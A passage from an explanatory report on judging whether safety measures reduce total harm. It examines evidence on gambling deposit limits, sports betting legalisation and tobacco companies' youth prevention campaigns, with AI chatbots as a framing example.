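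An analyst must count each response only once. If customers with a limit place larger bets, harm per use rises and r is smaller. If they place more bets of the same size, the increase counts toward g.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only harm and leaves out whatever people enjoy or gain. If the drivers in Washington did use their airbags to drive faster, they got something they wanted, even if they were no safer. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a strict utilitarian would subtract the pleasure of drug use from its harms, and might then regard a fall in casual use as a failure. Most people would refuse to count that pleasure for cocaine, but the benefits of a useful chatbot should count. A rise in total harm is therefore not enough to condemn the chatbot, though its benefits have to outweigh the added harm.

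Different harms are also hard to add together. Caulkins and Reuter ask what common unit could cover both battered children and burglaries, and conclude that there isn't one. Age detection raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it may protect teenagers from sexual material while exposing adults' private conversations to more analysis. Calculating each serious harm separately and showing all the results is better than combining them into a single number, which would hide disagreement about how to weigh them.

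Whoever calculates total harm also chooses which harms to count. Supervised injection sites, where people take illegal drugs with medical help at hand, prevent overdose deaths and infections. *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* argues that the sites' supporters tend to leave out the continuing harm of addiction to users and their families. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a company that defines safety for itself can also leave out harms.

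Total harm can also fall while harm shifts to people who deserve more protection. The National Academies chapter cites research finding that airbags reduced car deaths overall while deaths rose among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. The pedestrians and cyclists got no benefit from the airbags and had no say in their use.

Suppose a companion mode and its safeguards reduce total cases of serious harm from 100 a year to 90, but cases among teenagers rise from 10 to 20. If harm to a teenager should count three times as much as harm to an adult, the weighted total rises from 120 to 130. People can reasonably disagree about the weight, but they can't calculate a weighted total unless the company reports cases among teenagers separately.

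Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to include in the total. An AI product might cause 1,000 cases of ordinary harm a year and also have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster that harms a million people. This risk adds 1,000 expected cases a year, doubling the total, but in almost every year the company's data will show no sign of it. Even ten years without a disaster would rule out only annual chances above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

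No holdout or customer survey will find a risk like that in time. The estimate must come from testing the product and working out how a disaster could happen, and it may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. The National Academies chapter cites methadone, a substitute for heroin, which could have drawn more people into addiction before anyone noticed. It recommends setting a higher standard of proof for such measures and introducing them in steps while watching the results closely.

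## Testing whether protective tools work: the evidence from gambling

The betting-site example assumed that 2 percent of customers set a deposit limit and that the limit cut the harm from their bets by 30 percent. Gambling is one of the few industries where researchers have been able to look for the real figures, because betting sites record every deposit and some have let outsiders study their customers.

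Most of this research covers a few responsible gambling tools. A *deposit limit* caps how much a customer can pay into an account in a day, week or month. *Pop-up messages* interrupt play, for example to tell people how long they have been gambling. *Self-exclusion* lets people ban themselves from a site or venue for a set period.

The best-known case for such tools is the Reno model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. In this model, the decision to gamble belongs to the gambler, and companies and governments should provide the information needed to make it well. Protective measures should interfere as little as possible with people who gamble for fun. A voluntary deposit limit fits the model well because it restricts only the gamblers who choose to set one.

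Critics such as Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argue that the model is libertarian ideology and asks too little of companies. They want governments to treat gambling as a public health problem, with measures such as compulsory loss limits and breaks in play. In *Innovation, transition, change*, a review of 142 academic papers, Wheaton, Collard and Nairn (2024) add that the phrase "responsible gambling" implies that people who come to harm were irresponsible, and leaves out the role of product design and advertising. Gambling companies funded their research centre through voluntary donations to a charity, a system that Britain has since replaced with a compulsory levy.

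The disagreement is partly about how far anyone should restrict adults for their own good. But the Reno model also depends on the factual assumption that people who need a limit will set a sensible one and keep to it.

### More limits, same losses

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether prompting people to set a deposit limit reduces their losses. Starting in 2016, software at Paf, a gambling company from Finland's self-governing Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to one of four groups. Three groups saw a prompt, either on the registration form, just before their first deposit or just after it. The control group saw no prompt but could find the tool on a page of safety settings. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slot machines.

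| When customers saw the prompt | Customers | Set a limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it | Lost money overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control) | 1,065 | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Before first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| After first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% |

A prompt at registration made customers about seven times as likely to set a limit. But prompted customers were as likely to lose money as the control group, and the size of their losses did not differ significantly. They also deposited as much and gambled on as many days.

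The trial rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. Among customers who lost money, those who were prompted lost an estimated 8 percent less (95 percent confidence interval, 20 percent less to 7 percent more). If losses are a fair measure of harm, an 8 percent reduction would give a break-even growth of about 9 percent. For the tenth of customers who gambled on the most days, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, although they are the people it is most important for a limit to help.

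Limits might still help the people who set them. The prompts led about 29 percent of customers to set a limit they would not otherwise have set. If each of those customers had lost 30 percent less as a result, the average loss across all prompted customers would have fallen by only about 9 percent, which the trial could easily have missed. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the prompt, not the limit. To test the limit, they would have to randomly assign people a compulsory limit of a certain size.

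Total harm, though, depends on the prompt's effect across all customers. The paper warns that companies could use such tools to market themselves as responsible, give gamblers a false sense of safety and encourage them to gamble more. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

### How a limit can fail to limit

More than a quarter of Paf's customers never came back after their first day of gambling, so a weekly limit could hardly have changed what they lost. Some limits were also very high. The typical weekly limit was about €50, but one in twenty customers who set a limit at registration chose €500 or more.

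Around a third of customers who set a limit raised or removed it within the 90 days, and this group lost more than customers who had never set one. Customers who reached a limit got a message with a link to change it, but an increase took seven days to take effect. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of gambling companies' plans for protecting customers in Sweden, found that companies often let people bypass a limit if they say they can afford to spend more.

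A customer who reaches a limit on one site can open an account on another. Paf's records could not show how often customers did this.

A deposit limit that covers every customer does not help if it is too high to affect most of them. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin, which by default let people deposit up to €1,000 a day or €5,000 a month. Over two years, only 160 of them, or 0.3 percent, ever tried to exceed a limit. Half of the others never deposited more than €40 in a day. After the few reached a limit, their average bet on events that had not yet started rose from €21 to €44. bwin could have advertised that a limit protected all its customers, but that would have been almost no evidence of whether the limit reduced harm.

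The design of the menu affects how high people set their deposit limits. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, invited 45,000 customers of the betting company bet365 to set a limit, and 1,731 did. Some saw the usual drop-down menu with very large amounts, some saw a menu with smaller amounts, and some typed a number into an empty box. Both new designs cut the average limit by almost half. Customers who used the usual menu deposited an average of £446 over the next 30 days, compared with £426 for the menu with smaller amounts and £361 for the empty box. The differences in deposits were not statistically significant, probably because so few people took part.

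Companies could still improve these menus a great deal. *Dark patterns in online gambling*, a review of manipulative design, describes limit menus whose first option is £5,000 and boxes that accept limits of up to £10 million. British sites already have to offer customers a limit when they register or first deposit money. According to the Gambling Commission's *New deposit limit rules provide clarity for consumers* (2025), further rules from June 2026 deal with how companies define and explain limits. Clearer wording would help customers understand the limits they set, but would not make them choose lower ones.

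### Why volunteers make a tool look better or worse than it is

When companies only make a tool available on their site, about one customer in a hundred uses it. At bwin, 567 of 47,134 customers set their own limit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31 percent set a limit. In that study, heavy gamblers who set a limit reduced their spending more than heavy gamblers who didn't.

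That result doesn't prove that limits work, though a company could present it as proof. Like the careful drivers who bought cars with airbags, the volunteers may differ from everyone else, a problem called *selection bias*. Somebody who sets a limit after a terrible month has probably decided to cut down, and might have done so without the tool. The terrible month may also have been unusual, and then the next one would probably have been better anyway.

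The Paf trial shows how such comparisons can mislead. In the control group, customers who found the tool by themselves and kept their limit lost about 2.8 times as much as customers with no limit. In the group prompted at registration, those who kept their limit lost about a third less than customers with no limit. Both comparisons cover only people who lost money. The tool was the same in both groups, but the prompt changed who used it, so an analyst who saw only one group might conclude either that limits nearly triple losses or that they cut losses by about a third.

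A randomised trial can have the same problem. Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, studied 26,560 customers of four Australian betting sites, most of whom received messages about deposit limits. Of those who received one, 0.71 percent set a limit within five days, compared with 0.08 percent of the control group. This is reliable evidence that the messages increased limit-setting. The paper also reports that customers who set limits reduced their losses compared with those who did not, but this comparison is not randomised, because customers chose whether to set a limit.

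Riley and colleagues contrast this result with the Paf trial's finding of no effect on losses. The two results don't conflict, because the Australian one compares people who set limits with people who didn't, while the Paf trial compares everyone who saw a prompt with everyone who didn't. The Australian messages could not have reduced total losses much. If all 161 people who set a limit after a message had stopped gambling completely, and they were average customers, losses among everyone who got a message would have fallen by 0.7 percent. Australian sites had already required customers to choose a limit or decline one, so the messages went to people who had declined.

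Gamblers' losses can fall a lot even without an intervention. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* reports what happened when a Swedish company phoned customers whose gambling looked risky. Their expected weekly losses, calculated from their bets and the games' odds, fell by about 25 percent over the next four weeks, but the control group's fell by 19 percent. Without a control group, the company could have claimed about four times the benefit that the comparison supports.

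### Where the evidence of benefit is better

Pop-up messages do fairly well in short experiments. Across 18 studies, they changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.75, but the effect varied widely between studies. Some studies took place in laboratories and some had no proper control group, so the average is weak evidence of how someone responds to seeing the same message for the hundredth time. Wheaton and colleagues found that general warnings had mixed effects on behaviour, while feedback about a person's own gambling reduced the time and money they spent.

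Self-exclusion is a stronger measure, and people who use it generally gamble less afterwards. In one study that Riley and colleagues cover, people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling after six months of exclusion, though the fifth who had tried to get around the ban improved less. In another, online poker players who had excluded themselves still spent less time and money on gambling than a matched comparison group a year after the ban ended. However, heavy gamblers who had chosen bans of under three months spent as much as similar players in the comparison group.

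Matching only partly solves the selection problem, because people who ban themselves have already taken a serious step towards stopping. A randomised trial of a seven-day ban found less craving but no change in short-term gambling habits. Enforcement is also inconsistent. In a multi-venue scheme that researchers followed for up to two years, about a third of members gambled at a venue they had asked to be banned from.

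Making limits compulsory avoids the problem of low uptake. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* examines sales by Finland's state gambling monopoly from 2019 to 2022, when the country reduced access to gambling machines and made players set limits. Total gambling in physical venues fell, and the monopoly's online sales did not rise to replace it. This is better evidence about total harm than any from voluntary tools, because it covers all of the monopoly's customers and includes the online gambling they might have switched to. But Finland introduced several restrictions around the same time, and the pandemic closed venues, so we can't tell how much of the fall the limits caused.

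A low starting amount also seems to help. The Behavioural Insights Team ran online trials with 2,114 British adults and found that people set significantly lower limits when a limit was compulsory and started at £50, even though they could change that amount. Six in ten supported a compulsory limit. But these were choices in an experiment, and people may choose differently when they want to place a bet.

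*Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023), also by the Behavioural Insights Team, tested different versions of a banking app with 6,049 gamblers. All versions offered a complete block on gambling payments, and most also offered a spending limit. People set lower limits when the starting amount was low, but the researchers warned that people already suffering harm might choose a limit instead of a block. A new protective tool could therefore make some people less safe by drawing them away from a stronger one.

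Recent trials suggest that companies could do more to protect customers by selling less aggressively than by teaching them to be careful. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* tested a video and a quiz on customers of an online casino, with almost 11,000 people in each comparison. Neither changed how much people gambled or whether they used protective tools, although customers who had to complete the lesson before playing gambled somewhat less than those who could skip it. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026) reported a randomised experiment in which people who opted out of betting companies' direct marketing placed fewer bets, spent less and reported 67 percent fewer short-term harms than the control group.

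A gambling company has a financial reason to prefer the quiz, because much of its income may come from very few people. The bookmaker PointsBet made 70 percent of its profits in the 2019 financial year from 0.5 percent of its customers, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in the Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*. A limit that stopped those people from spending would cost the company a lot of money.

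The evidence remains thin across the field. In *Effects of prevention and harm reduction interventions on gambling behaviours*, McMahon, Thomson and colleagues examined ten earlier reviews and found 13 studies of limits, six of which reported benefits. The quality of the evidence was generally poor, and hardly any studies examined what happens when governments reduce the supply of gambling. Riley and colleagues, in a newer review of 55 studies from 2015 to 2022, still call for more research on whether the tools work. They attribute low uptake partly to people thinking the tools are for addicts.

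### Sports betting in the United States after 2018

Responsible gambling tools have spread in Britain while online gambling losses have risen quickly. The major licensed online companies all offer deposit limits, yet the Behavioural Insights Team reports that people in Great Britain lost £5.68 billion gambling online in the year to March 2020, up from £2.24 billion five years earlier. Some of that money had presumably moved online from betting shops, and the growth doesn't prove that the tools attracted anyone.

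The United States offers a better test, because its states legalised sports betting at different times. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from allowing it. Six years later, 38 states had some form of legal sports betting, and 30 of them allowed it online. Legalisation came with protective tools, as states generally required licensed companies to offer self-exclusion and to put a helpline number in their advertisements.

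In *Sports Betting Across Borders* (2026), Goss and Mangrum compared counties in states that had legalised mobile betting with counties at least 60 miles from any such state. Legalisation increased spending at online bookmakers roughly tenfold, and about 3 percent of the population took up betting. In the New York Fed's *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), the same researchers report that the average deposit per bettor has been level since 2022. The market has kept growing mainly because more people are betting.

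After a tenfold rise in spending, harm per dollar must fall by 90 percent to keep total harm level, and no tool in the trials comes close to that. However, this comparison overstates the case against the industry because the data omit cash bets with illegal bookmakers and so exaggerate how much betting grew.

Goss and Mangrum also found that the share of people with an account at least 90 days overdue rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 10.7 percent, and that the increase passed half a point after three years. People under 40 drove the increase, and their rate of overdue credit card accounts rose by about one point. If all the extra overdue debt belonged to the 3 percent who had taken up betting, their risk of falling behind would have roughly doubled. But people who already bet may have started betting more, so this calculation may attribute too much of the harm to new bettors.

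One result fits the explanation badly. Counties outside the legal states but within 15 miles of one had only about 14 percent as much extra betting as counties inside them. If overdue debt rose in proportion to betting, it should have increased by about 0.04 points in those nearby counties, but the estimate was almost 0.2. People who drive across a state line to bet may be unusually heavy gamblers, or something else may have pushed up debt in those places.

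In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024) used credit records from a sample of about 7 million Americans to compare changes in states that had legalised sports betting with changes over the same period in states that hadn't, or hadn't yet. In the later, published version, they report that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points where any sports betting became legal, and by about 12 points when states that already allowed betting in person added online betting.

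The 12-point figure is hard to believe. If the whole drop came from the 3 percent of people who took up betting, each of them would have lost about 400 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. Even if 8 percent of people bet, the average bettor would have lost 150 points. Goss and Mangrum found a fall of about one point, which implies a much more plausible loss of around 30 points for each new bettor.

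Estimates for bankruptcy vary too. Fortune (2026) quotes a 10 percent increase from a 2025 version of the Hollenbeck study, while the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) quotes 25 to 30 percent, or about 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year. A large percentage increase can still mean a small absolute risk. The Daily Citizen describes a 25 percent rise as one more bankruptcy for every 10,000 financially active consumers. How people place bets seems to matter a great deal. Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026) reports that neither research team found a significant change in bankruptcies from legal sports betting overall, but Hollenbeck's team found one from online betting.

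Bank records help explain how betting leads to debt. A team led by the finance researcher Scott Baker followed 230,000 households. About 8 percent used betting apps, which cost them an average of $1,100 a year. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that each extra dollar of online betting reduced a household's net savings by 99 cents on average, but by $3.07 among households with little saved. A drop three times the size of the bet suggests that some of these households were also borrowing or saving less in other ways.

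Evidence on people seeking help is more ambiguous. Hollenbeck and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper in which Taylor and others found that legalising online betting significantly increased calls to gambling helplines, but found no clear evidence on suicide. More calls probably mean more people in trouble, but they could also mean that more people have seen the helpline number in a betting advertisement, in which case a working safeguard would make the harm look worse.

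Not everyone accepts that legalisation damaged household finances. The gambling news site InGame covered a study by a researcher named Mandel, who found that credit scores in the first states to legalise rose by 1.8 percent, the same as the national average. Bankruptcies fell by 49 percent in New Jersey between 2019 and 2024 but only 28 percent in Alabama, which has no legal online betting. These before-and-after comparisons span the pandemic and its relief payments and don't adjust for other differences between New Jersey and Alabama, so they are weaker evidence than the studies by Hollenbeck's team and by Goss and Mangrum.

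None of this research can show what effect the protective tools had. Apps, advertising and safeguards arrived together, so the studies compare the whole package with no legal betting. The tools might have prevented a lot of harm, or they might have done nothing. To separate their effect, researchers would need similar states that legalised betting under different safety rules, or companies willing to withhold the tools from some customers for comparison. It is even harder to tell whether the states would have legalised betting without any safeguards.

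### Would people have bet illegally anyway?

The gambling industry replies that legal betting draws people away from illegal bookmakers, who offer no deposit limits and don't honour self-exclusion. If that is right, some of the apparent growth comes from people who were already betting illegally. Americans bet on sports before 2018, and some of them must have switched to legal betting.

Mandel's study gives this argument some support. It found that gambling spending stayed flat while legal sports betting grew from $920 million in 2019 to $13.7 billion in 2024, which is what would happen if people had mostly moved money from one kind of gambling to another. But a study of more than 180,000 households, reported by Semafor in July 2026, found that sports betting added to casino trips and lottery tickets rather than replacing them. Household bank records are better than national totals for detecting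 replacement, although they would miss cash that people used to hand to a bookmaker.

The credit studies avoid the problem of missing data. A credit report shows unpaid debts whether somebody lost the money on a licensed app or to a bookmaker in a bar, so the results already include any benefit from people leaving illegal betting. Overdue debts rose compared with other states, whereas they should have fallen or stayed level if legalisation had mainly moved gamblers to safer sites. This is the best available answer to the industry's argument, but it covers only financial harm. A gambler who used to owe money to a violent lender and now owes it to a credit card company is probably safer, even with a worse credit score.

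Companies similarly argue that strict limits will drive customers to illegal sites. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* explains why they worry. If a large share of revenue comes from big spenders, licensed companies could be in serious trouble once those customers reach a hard limit or move elsewhere. Limits differ by country. Germany's limit of €1,000 a month for online sports betting applies across all licensed companies, so a customer cannot get around it by opening a second account with another. Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, and players can ask for an exemption.

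Some people go elsewhere when one supplier stops them. Riley and colleagues describe research in which many gamblers excluded from casinos carried on in neighbouring jurisdictions. The evidence from Finland and Norway is more encouraging. The Finnish monopoly's online sales did not make up for the fall in sales at its venues, and closing gambling machines in Norway had not led to a large increase in online gambling, at least in the short term. But a monopoly's sales figures don't include bets on foreign websites. Bank records could show many of those payments, so the most convincing test of a strict limit would follow the same customers' bank accounts before and after it took effect, and count what they paid to every gambling site, licensed or not.

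## Testing who a prevention message serves: the tobacco industry's youth campaigns

From the 1980s, American tobacco companies ran youth prevention campaigns that consisted mostly of messages. Unlike a deposit limit, which blocks a payment once someone reaches it, these campaigns depended on what teenagers did after hearing them. The companies' internal files show that they hoped the campaigns would keep lawmakers from restricting the cigarettes they already sold. They had no new product to launch alongside the campaigns.

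### Two campaigns on television

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, ran "Think. Don't Smoke" on American television from 1998 to 2002. The campaign's budget was more than $100 million a year, according to *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002). Its advertisements typically showed confident teenagers explaining why they had firmly decided not to smoke. The advertisements did not mention addiction or the long-term damage to health.

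The American Legacy Foundation, a charity set up under the 1998 legal settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 US states, began a rival campaign called "truth" in February 2000. It targeted teenagers who were open to smoking and attacked the companies for marketing to the young and hiding the dangers. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates prevention programmes, the campaign's best-known advertisement showed young people piling 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the number of people tobacco killed each day.

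By the end of 2000, 75 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 could describe at least one "truth" advertisement, and 66 percent could describe one from Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign. The foundation's researchers scored teenagers' reactions from 0 to 4, with one point each for an advertisement being convincing, grabbing their attention, giving them good reasons not to smoke and getting them talking to friends. Teenagers who had ruled out smoking liked the campaigns about equally, scoring "truth" at 2.86 and "Think. Don't Smoke" at 2.73. Those who already smoked scored "truth" at 2.62 and "Think. Don't Smoke" at 2.05, its lowest score.

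But people can like an advertisement and still smoke, and these scores come from the organisation that made one of the two campaigns. Farrelly and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier studies reached different conclusions about which messages work. One found that teenagers responded best to attractive young people refusing a cigarette, as in a campaign from the state of Vermont. Another, based on 186 focus groups, found more support for attacks on the industry and warnings about secondhand smoke. Philip Morris's choice of message was therefore defensible given the earlier research, and the only way to find out which message worked was to see who started smoking.

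### Following pupils for three surveys

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, came closest to doing that. They surveyed 34,740 pupils in grades 6 to 12, then went back to the same schools twice before the end of 2002. 16,327 pupils answered all three surveys. They compared pupils who remembered seeing a campaign often with those who remembered seeing it rarely or never, and adjusted for differences such as age, television viewing and having friends who smoked.

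The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance gives odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Here, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among pupils with high recall of the campaign. The range in brackets is the 95 percent confidence interval, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

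| Outcome at the third survey | High recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" | High recall of "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks they will try a cigarette soon | 1.76 (1.10–2.83) | 0.48 (0.32–0.70) |
| Expects to smoke within a year | 1.02 (0.77–1.35) | 0.85 (0.69–1.05) |
| Expects to be smoking in five years | 1.13 (0.75–1.68) | 0.62 (0.48–0.81) |
| Would accept a cigarette from a best friend | 1.09 (0.82–1.45) | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) |
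| No firm decision against smoking | 1.19 (0.90–1.59) | 0.78 (0.62–0.99) |
| Has started smoking (any in past 30 days) | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) |
| Smokes on at least 20 days in 30 | 1.07 (0.71–1.62) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |

The odds ratio of 1.76 reflects a small absolute difference, because only about 4 percent of pupils came to think they would smoke soon. Based on that average, it corresponds to a rise from roughly 3 percent of pupils with low recall to a little over 5 percent of those with high recall. The odds ratio of 0.75 for "truth" is a smaller relative change but a larger absolute one, from about 18 percent of pupils starting to smoke to about 14 percent.

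Odds ratios are even easier to misread when an outcome is common. Among pupils already at risk of smoking, high recall of "truth" had an odds ratio of 2.57 for believing that a pack a day is harmful. The paper describes the pupils with high recall as 2.6 times more likely to believe it. But about 64 percent of the low-recall group probably believed it already, and 2.6 times that share would exceed 100 percent. The share in the high-recall group was about 82 percent.

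Only one of the seven results for Philip Morris's campaign is statistically significant, the link between recalling the campaign and intending to smoke soon. This is odd because somebody who expects to smoke soon should also expect to smoke within a year, yet recall made no difference to whether pupils expected to smoke within a year. Chance alone does not explain this very well, because pupils with medium recall also had raised odds of intending to smoke soon (1.47, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.78). Still, if the campaign was pushing pupils towards cigarettes, it should have affected the answers to more than one of the five questions about intentions.

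Davis and colleagues also did not show that the campaign was harmless. Fewer than 7 percent of pupils had high recall of it, so the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the effect on the odds of starting to smoke runs from a 12 percent reduction to a 63 percent increase.

### The trouble with asking what people remember

The study began as an experiment in which researchers matched communities and randomly chose some to receive extra "truth" advertising. But the extra advertising barely changed how many pupils said they had seen the campaign, and it produced no significant differences between communities in beliefs or smoking. The researchers then compared individual pupils by what they remembered, which wasn't randomly assigned.

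The survey evidence is open to *recall bias*, which arises when people's memory of an exposure is related to the outcome for reasons other than the exposure's effect. A pupil who is thinking about trying a cigarette may pay more attention to any advertisement about smoking. One who already dislikes tobacco companies may enjoy the "truth" advertisements attacking them and remember those better. Either tendency would produce an association in the table even if the advertisements had no effect. Smokers and non-smokers remembered the campaigns at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first survey didn't ask how often pupils had seen them.

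One result suggests that recall reflected more than exposure to the advertisements. Among pupils at low risk of smoking, high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" was associated with 41 percent higher odds of believing that smoking kills one in three people who start young, although the campaign did not address long-term health effects. Pupils who remember one anti-smoking message may also pay more attention to others, such as those in health class.

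*Attrition*, the loss of people between surveys, is a further problem. More than half the pupils dropped out of the study, and smokers and pupils with low expectations at school were more likely to leave. Davis and his co-authors gave extra weight to the remaining pupils who most resembled those who had left. This corrects for differences that the first survey measured, but not for pupils who looked ordinary in that survey, then started smoking and stopped coming to school.

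One of the four authors, Jennifer Duke, worked for the American Legacy Foundation. Unlike the Paf trial's result on deposit limits, this one favours an author's employer. The analysis may be sound, but it would be better to have the same result from researchers with no stake in the campaign.

The other early finding against Philip Morris has the same weakness. *Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), a journal article with nearly the same title as the foundation's report, analysed two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds and found that those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements were more likely to be open to smoking. Two of the six authors were the foundation's president and its chief operating officer. The surveys also did not follow the same teenagers over time, so we can't tell whether the advertisements made them more open to smoking or whether those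 already curious about smoking were more likely to notice the advertisements.

Evidence that "truth" worked is stronger but not conclusive. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that the campaign may have stopped as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. But youth smoking was already falling when the campaign began, and CrimeSolutions advises caution because of how the studies were designed. A later analysis, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no association between exposure and young adults' smoking one and two years later. The paper suggests that the effect may fade, or that advertisements made for teenagers work less well on 19- and 20-year-olds.

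### Advertisements for parents

In 1999 Philip Morris also began telling parents to talk to their children about smoking, under the slogan "Talk. They'll Listen". *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) studied these advertisements along with the ones for teenagers. The researchers used television ratings from 75 media markets to estimate how many advertisements the average young person in each market had seen, which avoided relying on memory. They combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 pupils from 1999 to 2002. Two US government health institutes and a health charity funded the study.

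The advertisements for teenagers had little relation to smoking. But among pupils in grades 10 and 12, each additional advertisement for parents seen in the four months before the survey was associated with 12 percent higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. Pupils who saw more of the parent advertisements also thought smoking was less harmful, approved of it more and had stronger intentions to smoke. If 20 percent of pupils would otherwise have smoked in the past month, 12 percent higher odds would raise the figure to about 22 percent.

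*New Study Finds Tobacco Industry “Prevention” Ads Don’t Work* (2006), from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, provides a useful comparison. A year earlier, researchers had used the same method to study state governments' campaigns, and pupils exposed to those were *less* likely to have smoked. So results from this method do not always show harm from anti-smoking advertisements, and television can apparently do some good.

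Philip Morris declined to comment on the study's validity. Its spokesman said that many experts consider parents the greatest single influence on a child's decision not to smoke, as HealthDay reported in *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* (2006). That may be true, and it is a reason to try to reach parents, but the study examined the effects of the company's own attempt to do so.

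Cheryl Olson gave a fuller defence in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*. She is a public health researcher who advised Philip Morris on material for parents and smokers, though not on the television advertisements. She pointed out that pupils had seen an average of only 1.13 parent advertisements in four months, or about half a minute out of some 22,000 minutes of television. She found it absurd to attribute such a large effect to so little exposure.

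It is hard to believe that seeing one more 30-second commercial aimed at parents raised a teenager's odds of smoking by 12 percent. Something else about the places or periods with more advertisements may explain the association. Wakefield and colleagues controlled for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking television advertising, but they could not control for everything. *Harmful Marketing*, an article on advertising's effects on health, describes an industry campaign for parents that companies introduced in states considering restrictions on marketing to the young. If Philip Morris placed its commercials in a similar way, and teenage smoking was a growing worry in those places, the company would have been advertising more in response to teenage smoking.

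Olson also argued that with such a large sample the researchers should have used 99 percent confidence intervals instead of 95 percent. This makes less difference than she implied. The 99 percent intervals for all four associations, recalculated from the published figures, still exclude 1, though two do so so narrowly that rounding could change the result. A more serious concern is that every pupil in a media market has the same exposure figure at a given time, so the 103,172 pupils provide far fewer than 103,172 independent comparisons.

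Her complaint that the study combined two companies' advertisements is fair, but it applies only to the advertisements for teenagers, because Philip Morris made all the ones for parents.

Olson's evidence for the company's work was mostly about distribution. Philip Morris had handed out 70 million brochures for parents, and she had heard that its website for people trying to quit was the most visited in the country. Neither fact shows whether the work kept any children from smoking. Her argument that one advertisement in four months was too little exposure to do harm also implies that the campaign could not have done much good.

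### How a prevention message might backfire

Critics usually object that the industry's campaigns presented smoking as an adult choice. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, found this theme throughout the companies' programmes. The tobacco company Lorillard, for example, used the slogan "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen", which limits the warning to teenagers. A teenager who wants to seem grown up might hear such a message as a recommendation. The companies had reason to know this, since their own research had identified the "forbidden fruit" appeal as important in teenage experimentation, according to *Distilling the curriculum*. That paper found similar themes in school programmes that alcohol companies paid for.

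Carolyn Levy, who ran Philip Morris's youth programmes, testified in court that they aimed to delay smoking until 18, whereas public health campaigns try to prevent it altogether. A campaign that kept every child off cigarettes until 18 would still be a great success, because most smokers start as teenagers and many of them would never start if they reached 18 without smoking. Critics treat Levy's testimony as an admission, but the lack of evidence that the programmes achieved their aim is a bigger problem than the aim itself.

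Davis's study gives little support to the forbidden-fruit theory, though the theory makes sense. Among pupils at low risk, those with high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" had 40 percent higher odds of saying that not smoking is a way to express independence. If the campaign had made cigarettes look like a sign of adulthood, that answer should have become less common.

Another explanation is what the companies left out. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* reports that Landman and her co-authors examined nearly 500 internal documents and found no evidence that the programmes discussed nicotine addiction. The programmes also didn't discuss advertising. In a 1991 discussion paper, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, listed as one of their benefits that they reinforced the belief that peer pressure, not advertising,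 causes young people to smoke.

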